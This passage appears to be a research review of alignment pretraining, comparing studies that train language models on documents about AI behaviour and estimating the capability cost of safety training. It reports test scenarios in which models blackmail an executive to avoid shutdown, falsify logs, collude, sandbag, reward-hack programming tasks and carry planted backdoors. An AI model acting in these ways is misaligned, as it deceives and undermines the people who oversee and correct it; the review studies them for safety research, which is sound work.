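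OpenAI also ran seven tests of the models' answers in conversation, including tests of compliance with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, and a scenario in which the model can use blackmail to avoid being replaced. The aligned and misaligned models scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned model did better on blackmail, but the misaligned model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the baseline on every test, and much better on those two.

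The third group of tests gave the models tasks as agents. Some offered chances to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose, and others were programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The aligned model was the best of the three at avoiding collusion with other agents and falsification of logs, but the worst on a test of checking long documents. The three models' average results across all the agent tests did not differ significantly. Their general capability, as measured by GPQA Diamond and CodeForces, did not differ either, so the documents did not visibly reduce capability, but they also had little visible benefit.

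OpenAI's explanation for the chat results is that training on documents about alignment failures may help a model learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning, whether or not the AI in the documents gives in to temptation. That would fit Tice and colleagues' odd finding that documents about misaligned AI reduced misalignment after post-training. But the baseline model was given no extra text. A fourth model, trained on 340 million tokens about something else, would show whether the subject of the documents mattered.

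The aligned model seems to have kept its lead over the baseline on the multiple-choice questions throughout reinforcement learning, so the benefit may never have carried over to agent tasks. In its own summary, OpenAI leans towards a different explanation, that reasoning training erased the benefit. A developer could address erasure by adding documents later or repeating them during post-training, but would need different documents if the benefit never generalised.

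### Anthropic's test with harmlessness training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used different documents. Many discuss Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should think, behave and set priorities. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafted the documents, rewrote them to fit the constitution better, and scored them so the researchers could discard the weaker ones. The rest of the corpus was fiction about AI systems that behave admirably, often with narration of the character's reasons and feelings.

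The main test was also a blackmail scenario. The model reads emails revealing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can threaten to expose the affair. None of the documents targeted this situation. A corpus of over 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and a large corpus that emphasized positive stories lowered it from 65% to 19%. All the models compared also had some ordinary chat training.

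The rate kept falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens, the largest size tested. The smaller corpora were not random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content could explain some of the trend, though the researchers expect that effect to be small. Content did matter elsewhere, since adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which characters handle difficult conversations in a psychologically healthy way reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

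To find out whether the benefit would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model (Haiku is Anthropic's smaller line) and applied the same reinforcement learning to each:

- **Baseline.** General chat and agent training, with no constitution documents.
- **Documents only.** The constitution documents, then the same general training.
- **Documents and harmlessness examples.** The constitution documents, then high-quality conversations about avoiding harm.
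- **Documents and questions about values.** The constitution documents, then conversations in which the model explains its values and beliefs.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that started out more aligned kept their lead throughout, on the blackmail-style tests, on questions about the constitution and on an automated assessment of a wider range of behaviour. Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two also had better conversations in their fine-tuning data.

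The reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. The result is good evidence that the effects of the two kinds of training add together, but much weaker evidence that the documents' effect would survive a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where much of the growth in post-training has been. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

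They also say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Anthropic has used them in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but those models also had other changes to their safety training, some very effective. In one experiment, fine-tuning on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma cut misaligned actions from 22% to about 1%. The low blackmail rates of recent Claude models therefore can't be credited to the documents alone.

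Neither account reports a capability benchmark for the models trained on constitution documents. Anthropic would be unlikely to use the method in production if the losses were large, but it could easily lower scores by a point or two.

### When post-training rewards bad behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues at Geodesic Research, an alignment research group, tested post-training that actively teaches misbehaviour, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did. They midtrained Nemotron on their documents that confine misbehaviour to a context marked by an invented word, then fine-tuned it on risky advice in that context. The model gave risky advice outside the context 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without that midtraining. Scores on eight capability benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics, mostly stayed within a narrow range.

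A follow-up experiment replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice, for 2,000 steps of 64 answers each (128,000 in total). An untreated model became misaligned on almost every test. When the documents covered three kinds of misbehaviour, misalignment stayed close to zero outside the special context in every run. Documents covering only one kind slowed the spread of misalignment but did not reliably stop it.

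That success may have been partly luck. When the researchers midtrained another model on a fresh sample of the same size and kinds of documents, it resisted reinforcement learning much less well. Using more documents also did not necessarily make the model safer. In fine-tuning experiments with 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of documents, the rate of risky advice outside the special context was lowest at 300 million tokens, at 26%, and rose to 38% at 1.8 billion. The researchers suggest that with enough documents, the examples of misbehaviour may influence the model more than the rule that confines them to that context.

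The boundary was also imperfect, because telling the fine-tuned model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word, raised its rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. Inoculation prompting, a much simpler method that needs no midtraining, did as well or better in most comparisons. In this method, the developer adds an instruction to the fine-tuning data that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to misbehave on request instead of by default.

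Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that training on documents can fail after very little reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.3, an already post-trained 70-billion-parameter model, on about 200 million tokens of documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to cheat in training often become misaligned in other ways, and the researchers hoped the documents would break this link. The model did come to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged.

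They then trained it for just 24 steps on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. Its misalignment scores over four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. The documents had made misalignment worse, while inoculation prompting on the original model prevented the increase. If all nine scores came from the same distribution, the four with the documents would all be higher than the other five by chance once in 126 times.

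Jose and Stastny propose that documents can create new associations but struggle to override old ones. Pretraining had presumably already linked cheating with bad character. When they instead used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, which had no earlier connection to it, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views. The proposal also fits O'Brien and colleagues' partial success, since an invented word has no earlier associations to override. If they are right, documents would struggle to counteract decades of science fiction about treacherous machines, although Anthropic's stories were meant to do that and seem to have helped.

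Baines and colleagues found that the benefit can also shrink when reinforcement learning replaces training on example answers. In their 26-billion-parameter model, this change cut the effect of the charter documents from 34 points to 8, although the training assignments gave the model no reason to prefer profit. When the model could reason before answering, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

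### Why the results differ

The table compares the four studies that trained models on documents about AI behaviour.

| Study | Documents | Tokens | Later training | Benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI systems resisting temptation | 340 million | Reasoning, with no safety training | Clear on similar questions, none on average in agent tasks |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI | Up to 350 million | Chat training, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Lead kept on all three groups of tests |
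| O'Brien and colleagues | Misbehaviour confined to a special context | 300 million | 200,000 conversations, then training on risky advice | Large, but sensitive to prompts and settings |
| Jose and Stastny | Reward hacking as acceptable | 200 million | 24 steps that rewarded cheating | None, and misalignment increased |

The amount of data probably doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disagree, because they used similar amounts. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic saw large effects with about that many and some effect with only 14 million tokens of stories.

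Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Blackmail was Anthropic's main test, and OpenAI's aligned model also did substantially better than its baseline on a version of the same scenario. If OpenAI had reported only that test, its study would have looked like a success. Anthropic's wider assessment suggests its gains extended beyond blackmail, but Anthropic did not run OpenAI's tests of cheating on impossible programming tasks.

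The later safety training is probably the main cause, though only an experiment could establish this. Minder and colleagues' results support this explanation. On questions about its written values, their model with first-person comments led the untreated one by only 2.8 points just before post-training, a gap that chance could explain. After both models had post-training based on the same values, the lead was 11.5 points. OpenAI's post-training contained nothing that could bring out such a difference, whereas Anthropic's rewarded the behaviour that the documents described.

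The documents also differ. Tice and colleagues' documents show unnamed or fictional AI systems making the right choice in a particular dilemma. Anthropic's documents describe the character of Claude, the assistant that post-training produces, and explain the principles behind its choices. A model may apply a lesson about Claude more readily when it is acting as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the prompt gave the AI system a different name.

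An experiment could separate these explanations by varying both the documents and the post-training. Researchers would midtrain copies of one base model on Tice and colleagues' documents, on constitution documents and stories, or on the same amount of ordinary text. They would then give each version reasoning training, both with and without harmlessness training, and run both developers' tests before, during and after it. If only the constitution documents kept their benefit without harmlessness training, the content of the documents would be the main cause. If both kinds of documents kept their benefit only with harmlessness training, the later training would be the main cause.

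With three seeds, this design needs 18 runs. O'Brien and colleagues' runs on the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron took about 690 chip-hours each, so 18 would take about 12,400, less than Tice and colleagues needed to train one 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. But those runs used light post-training, with 200,000 examples. With 7 million, the total would be about 140,000 chip-hours, assuming that the examples are equally long and that time grows in proportion to tokens. Examples with long reasoning or a full course of reinforcement learning would raise it further.

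## The total tax across pretraining and post-training

If the benefit of alignment pretraining survives post-training, a developer might need less safety training later. The full pipeline could then reduce capabilities less overall, even if the pretraining step makes the base model slightly worse. Testing this would require adding up the capability lost at every stage and comparing pipelines that produce equally safe models. No study of alignment pretraining has done the full calculation, though several have measured parts of it.

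### Adding up the stages

Take a pipeline with no safety measures, which uses $C$ operations for pretraining and for the ordinary post-training that makes a model useful. A second pipeline uses the same $C$ but also has to meet a safety target, such as a misalignment rate of at most 5%. It uses $P$ more operations to prepare pretraining data and $S$ more for safety post-training. Its finished model is only as capable as one that the first pipeline could produce with $C'$ operations. The total tax is

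$$T = (C - C') + P + S$$

The term in brackets is the capability lost, expressed as compute, and the rest is extra compute. Dividing $T$ by $C + P + S$ gives the share of compute lost. The developer wants the mix of early and late measures that meets the target with the lowest $T$. Some methods, such as SafeBeam, also use extra compute for every answer, in addition to $T$.

The target needs more than one number. Canale's proposed protocol also limits how often the model may refuse harmless requests, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

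Most definitions of the tax don't specify a safety level. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts a model's score on general tests after safety training from its score before, and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) does the same for reasoning tests. Both use the pretrained model as the baseline, so any damage from pretraining lowers the "before" score and isn't counted in the tax. A model weakened by alignment pretraining could even seem to have a smaller tax, because it had less capability to lose. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much less useful a model's answers to harmless requests become, and explicitly excludes data filtering.

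### Why identical post-training gives the wrong comparison

After identical post-training, Tice and colleagues' untreated model had a misalignment rate of 34%, while their model trained with positive documents throughout had a rate of 9% and a benchmark average 4.6 points lower. This comparison doesn't show whether intervening later in training would have made the model equally safe with a smaller drop in benchmark performance.

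To answer that, someone would have to continue the untreated model's safety training until it also reached 9%, and then test its capabilities. Alignment pretraining would have preserved more capability if the untreated model had lost six points by then, but less if it had lost only one.

The untreated model might never reach 9% with the same kind of data. Tice and colleagues note that their post-training examples mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while their test questions concern deception and power-seeking. A fair comparison needs post-training data that targets the same risks as the pretraining documents.

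### The argument for paying early

A model that starts closer to the target should need less correction. Sam and colleagues found that when safety interventions started earlier in pretraining, simple classifiers could use the model's internal activity to separate safe from harmful text more cleanly. A model that already makes this distinction should need fewer examples to learn which requests to refuse, and should mistakenly refuse fewer harmless ones. The models with earlier interventions did comply slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

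The effects of early training may also last longer. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages: pretraining on web text, post-training on a target subject such as music, and fine-tuning on a different subject, such as chemistry. For some models, they also included some of the music data in pretraining. In one comparison, all the 135-million-parameter models predicted music about equally well right after post-training. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it.

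Those models had also seen more music in total, so the researchers repeated the test with a fixed amount of music data, divided between the two stages. Moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training but better after the later fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that the best split puts some of the data in each stage. If safety data behaves like music, a developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model should put some of it in pretraining.

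*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports a similar benefit in 1-billion-parameter models trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Repeating a 300-million-token specialist dataset throughout pretraining, then fine-tuning on it, matched the standard recipe's best result with 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. The models also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning. But the datasets contained chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs, and the study measured how well the models predicted such text. Neither study shows that a disposition to behave well would last in the same way.

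Geodesic Research, the group behind the experiments of Tice and colleagues, gives a different reason to act early. It suspects that long reinforcement learning for capabilities is the most important source of misalignment, and that the resulting habits may be hard to remove. If so, late training could not reach some safety targets at all, and for those targets there would be no point in comparing its tax with that of early training.

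### The argument for paying late

Developers build many models from one base model. If a safety measure in pretraining reduces the base model's capabilities, all of those models inherit the loss, including models for uses where the measure brings no benefit.

Late training is also much easier to improve by trial and error. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of examples in which an assistant resists temptation. Its average misalignment rate on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that better explained the assistant's values lowered it to about 3%, and about 85 million tokens of them lowered it to about 1%. The 3-million-token set of ethical-advice conversations did equally well, but without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

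A developer who had included the first dataset in a pretraining run would have had to accept the resulting model or start again. At the scale Tice and colleagues used, starting again would take another 20,000 H100-hours. By comparison, Canale's main set of 67 fine-tuning runs, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, took 68 GPU-hours in total.

Late training can also make models forget general skills. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that making pretraining text 1% of the fine-tuning data greatly reduced this forgetting. In one setup, that was about 600,000 tokens. OpenAI used a similar method for InstructGPT. This weakens the argument that safety training has to come early to protect capabilities, but the method doesn't stop later fine-tuning from eroding the safety training.

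Geodesic Research is moving from full pretraining runs to midtraining, which is a compromise. It says midtraining worked well enough in its earlier experiments and allows work on larger and more capable open models, and that frontier developers advised that midtraining is easier to add to their pipelines. The group now mostly uses a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that someone else pretrained. Its earlier Nemotron experiments took about 690 chip-hours per run. At that rate, testing ten versions of a dataset would take about 6,900 chip-hours, compared with 200,000 for full pretraining runs on the much smaller models of Tice and colleagues.

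### An example in which either side can win

All the numbers in this example are invented. A pipeline with no safety measures uses 100 units of compute and produces a model with a misalignment rate of 40%. Each round of safety post-training halves the rate. A round takes 1 unit of compute and reduces capability by as much as losing 3 units of compute would, so it adds 4 units to the total tax.

Alignment pretraining lowers the starting rate to 10%. It adds 5 units of tax: 2 for preparing the data and 3 for the lost capability. To reach a target of 5%, the untreated model needs three rounds of post-training and the treated model needs one. The table shows the total tax in this case and in two variations.

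| Situation | Post-training only | Alignment pretraining, then post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Target of 5%, 4 units per round | 3 × 4 = 12 | 5 + 1 × 4 = 9 |
| Target of 5%, 2 units per round | 3 × 2 = 6 | 5 + 1 × 2 = 7 |
| Target of 20%, 4 units per round | 1 × 4 = 4 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

Alignment pretraining reduces the total capability loss when post-training removes a lot of capability and the safety target is strict. If a better post-training method halves the loss from each round, relying on post-training alone loses less in total. The same is true with the looser target, because the alignment-pretrained model starts out safer than it needs to be.

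Even in the first row, the 3-unit advantage is easily lost. If the developer makes a second model from the same base for a purpose that needs no safety training, that model loses 3 units of capability without any benefit, which cancels the advantage. A 3% chance that a mistake in the documents forces the developer to repeat the 100-unit run would also cancel it, on average.

Alignment pretraining can reduce the total tax by at most the tax from the post-training it replaces.

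### Taxes measured in post-training

Some of the largest reported taxes come from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took three such models, each with about 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on 1,000 safety examples, repeated five times. They tried two datasets:

- **DirectRefusal** pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal.
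- **SafeChain** has long chains of thought written by another reasoning model.

Each cell in the table shows two percentages, first the model's accuracy on the GPQA science questions and then the share of harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4 | 35.4 / 0.8 | 51.5 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 54.5 / 42.1 |
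| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 34.8 / 1.2 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model scored before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered it to 56.3%. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 questions, so the SafeChain drop is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. The DirectRefusal drop is about seven standard errors.

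SafeChain appears to impose a smaller tax on reasoning than DirectRefusal, but the two versions of s1.1-32B differ greatly in safety. The DirectRefusal version gives harmful answers 0.8% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the SafeChain version. For a fair comparison, the researchers could have stopped the DirectRefusal training when the rate fell to 30.8% and tested the model's reasoning at that point. With LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points without making the model any safer.

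The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips, or 1.3 to 2 chip-hours, so almost all of the tax was lost capability. Part of that loss may come from DirectRefusal's 1,000 examples of very short reasoning, which could teach the model to think less about every question. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of DirectRefusal's apparent safety could come from refusing too much.

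Newer methods try to reduce this tax. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA with SafeChain, whose examples came from a related DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model already writes. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further and has each model write its own safety reasoning while steering it towards refusing. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this produced better safety than a standard reinforcement learning method, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another approach, which during safety training freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* selects examples of moderate difficulty and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

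The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. In earlier work by Bai and colleagues, RLHF left the average scores of larger models unchanged or improved them. When post-training doesn't reduce capability, alignment pretraining has no loss to prevent, so it is worth doing only if it provides safety that post-training can't.

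### How the burden grows with model size

Canale comes closest to measuring costs at a fixed level of safety. He defines the alignment burden as the amount of some resource that a given method needs to bring a model of size $N$ from a given starting point to a safety target, and models it as

$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}$$

He proposes three ways to measure it: the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds, the data or compute needed to reach the target, and the capability lost in reaching it. The third is the alignment tax at equal safety, but Canale measured only the second. The table shows how the compute needed grew with model size.

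| Problem to correct | Models | Exponent $\alpha$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks on text classifiers | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| False answers | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

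An exponent below 1 means the burden grows more slowly than model size. For the classifiers, the compute needed as a share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest. Canale treats sycophancy as undetermined because a stricter interval for its exponent extends above 1. For the other three problems, late correction took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, which weakens the case for intervening early.

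A hidden problem was much harder to correct. Canale planted a backdoor in models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that made them give a hostile reply to a trigger phrase. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size, but without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Late training may therefore need few examples to fix problems the developer knows about, but be unreliable for the rest.

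Canale also tested how much the starting point matters. Larger models gave fewer false answers before any correction, so they needed less correction to reach the target. When the target was instead to halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 (measured in the same way) to 0.57. Much of the larger models' advantage had come from starting closer to the target, and alignment pretraining is also supposed to move the starting point closer.

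But these figures all measure fine-tuning. Canale's runs added small sets of trainable parameters to finished models, and the classifier figures come from another team's adversarial fine-tuning. Neither varied the pretraining data, so we can't use the exponents to estimate how much less post-training a safer base model would need. The exponents also leave out the work of finding the failures and testing the corrected models. In Canale's runs on models of 3 billion parameters or more, evaluation took 45% to 71% of the GPU time.

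### What pretraining studies show about later savings

One pretraining study does allow a comparison at roughly equal safety. When Li, Chen and colleagues steered their models to similarly low toxicity, the loss rose much more in the model trained on clean text than in the one trained partly on 4chan posts. Filtering had therefore made the later safety step degrade the model more, though this result covers only one kind of harm and mainly one steering method.

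The shipping-charter experiments of Baines and colleagues allow a rough comparison of early and late data. In their two largest models, 164 fine-tuning examples that clearly favoured the charter (between 45,000 and 80,000 tokens) had about as much effect as 190 million tokens of charter documents.

By that measure, documents are a very inefficient way to teach behaviour that a developer can demonstrate directly. They make more sense when the developer can't demonstrate the behaviour, since the charter documents improved compliance with rules that the fine-tuning examples left out.

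Other studies gave treated and untreated models the same post-training and measured which ended up safer. The results of Minder and colleagues suggest that treated models may well gain more from each safety example. If so, they would need fewer examples, but nobody has measured how many fewer or tested whether the shorter training would preserve more capability. Evidence on refusals is also indirect. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering made refusal easier or harder to teach depending on the method.

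### An experiment at equal safety

To measure the total tax, researchers could combine each pretraining treatment with several amounts of safety post-training:

1. Train base models with ordinary data, with alignment documents in midtraining, and with the same documents throughout pretraining.
2. Give copies of each base model the same ordinary post-training, plus none, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 safety examples aimed at the same risks as the documents.
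3. Measure every finished model's misalignment rate, over-refusal and capabilities.
4. For each treatment, plot capability against misalignment rate, leaving out models that refuse too many harmless requests.
5. Compare the curves at the same misalignment rate, and add the compute used at each stage.

If the treated model's curve is higher at the target by more than enough to offset its extra compute, intervening during pretraining gives the lower total tax. The curves could cross, as in the invented example, where the looser target reversed the result. If no amount of post-training gets untreated models to the target, the researchers should report that instead of extrapolating the curve.

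The models also have to be equally safe on tests that the training data didn't imitate. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to their tests lowered the measured misalignment rate without a matching improvement on a broader assessment. Two pipelines could therefore score the same on the main test even if one was much safer in general. Repeating the tests after harmless fine-tuning would show whether safety learned early lasts longer.

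With three seeds per treatment, pretraining the nine base models at the scale of Tice and colleagues would take about 180,000 H100-hours. A version that needs much less compute is already possible, because Tice and colleagues have released their models. Supervised fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens should take roughly 150 H100-hours per model, judging by how long pretraining took. Three base models, five amounts of safety data and three post-training seeds would make 45 runs, or about 6,500 H100-hours. Each treatment would still rest on a single pretraining run, so a small difference in capability could be due to chance. But the experiment would show how many safety examples alignment pretraining saves, which nobody has yet measured.
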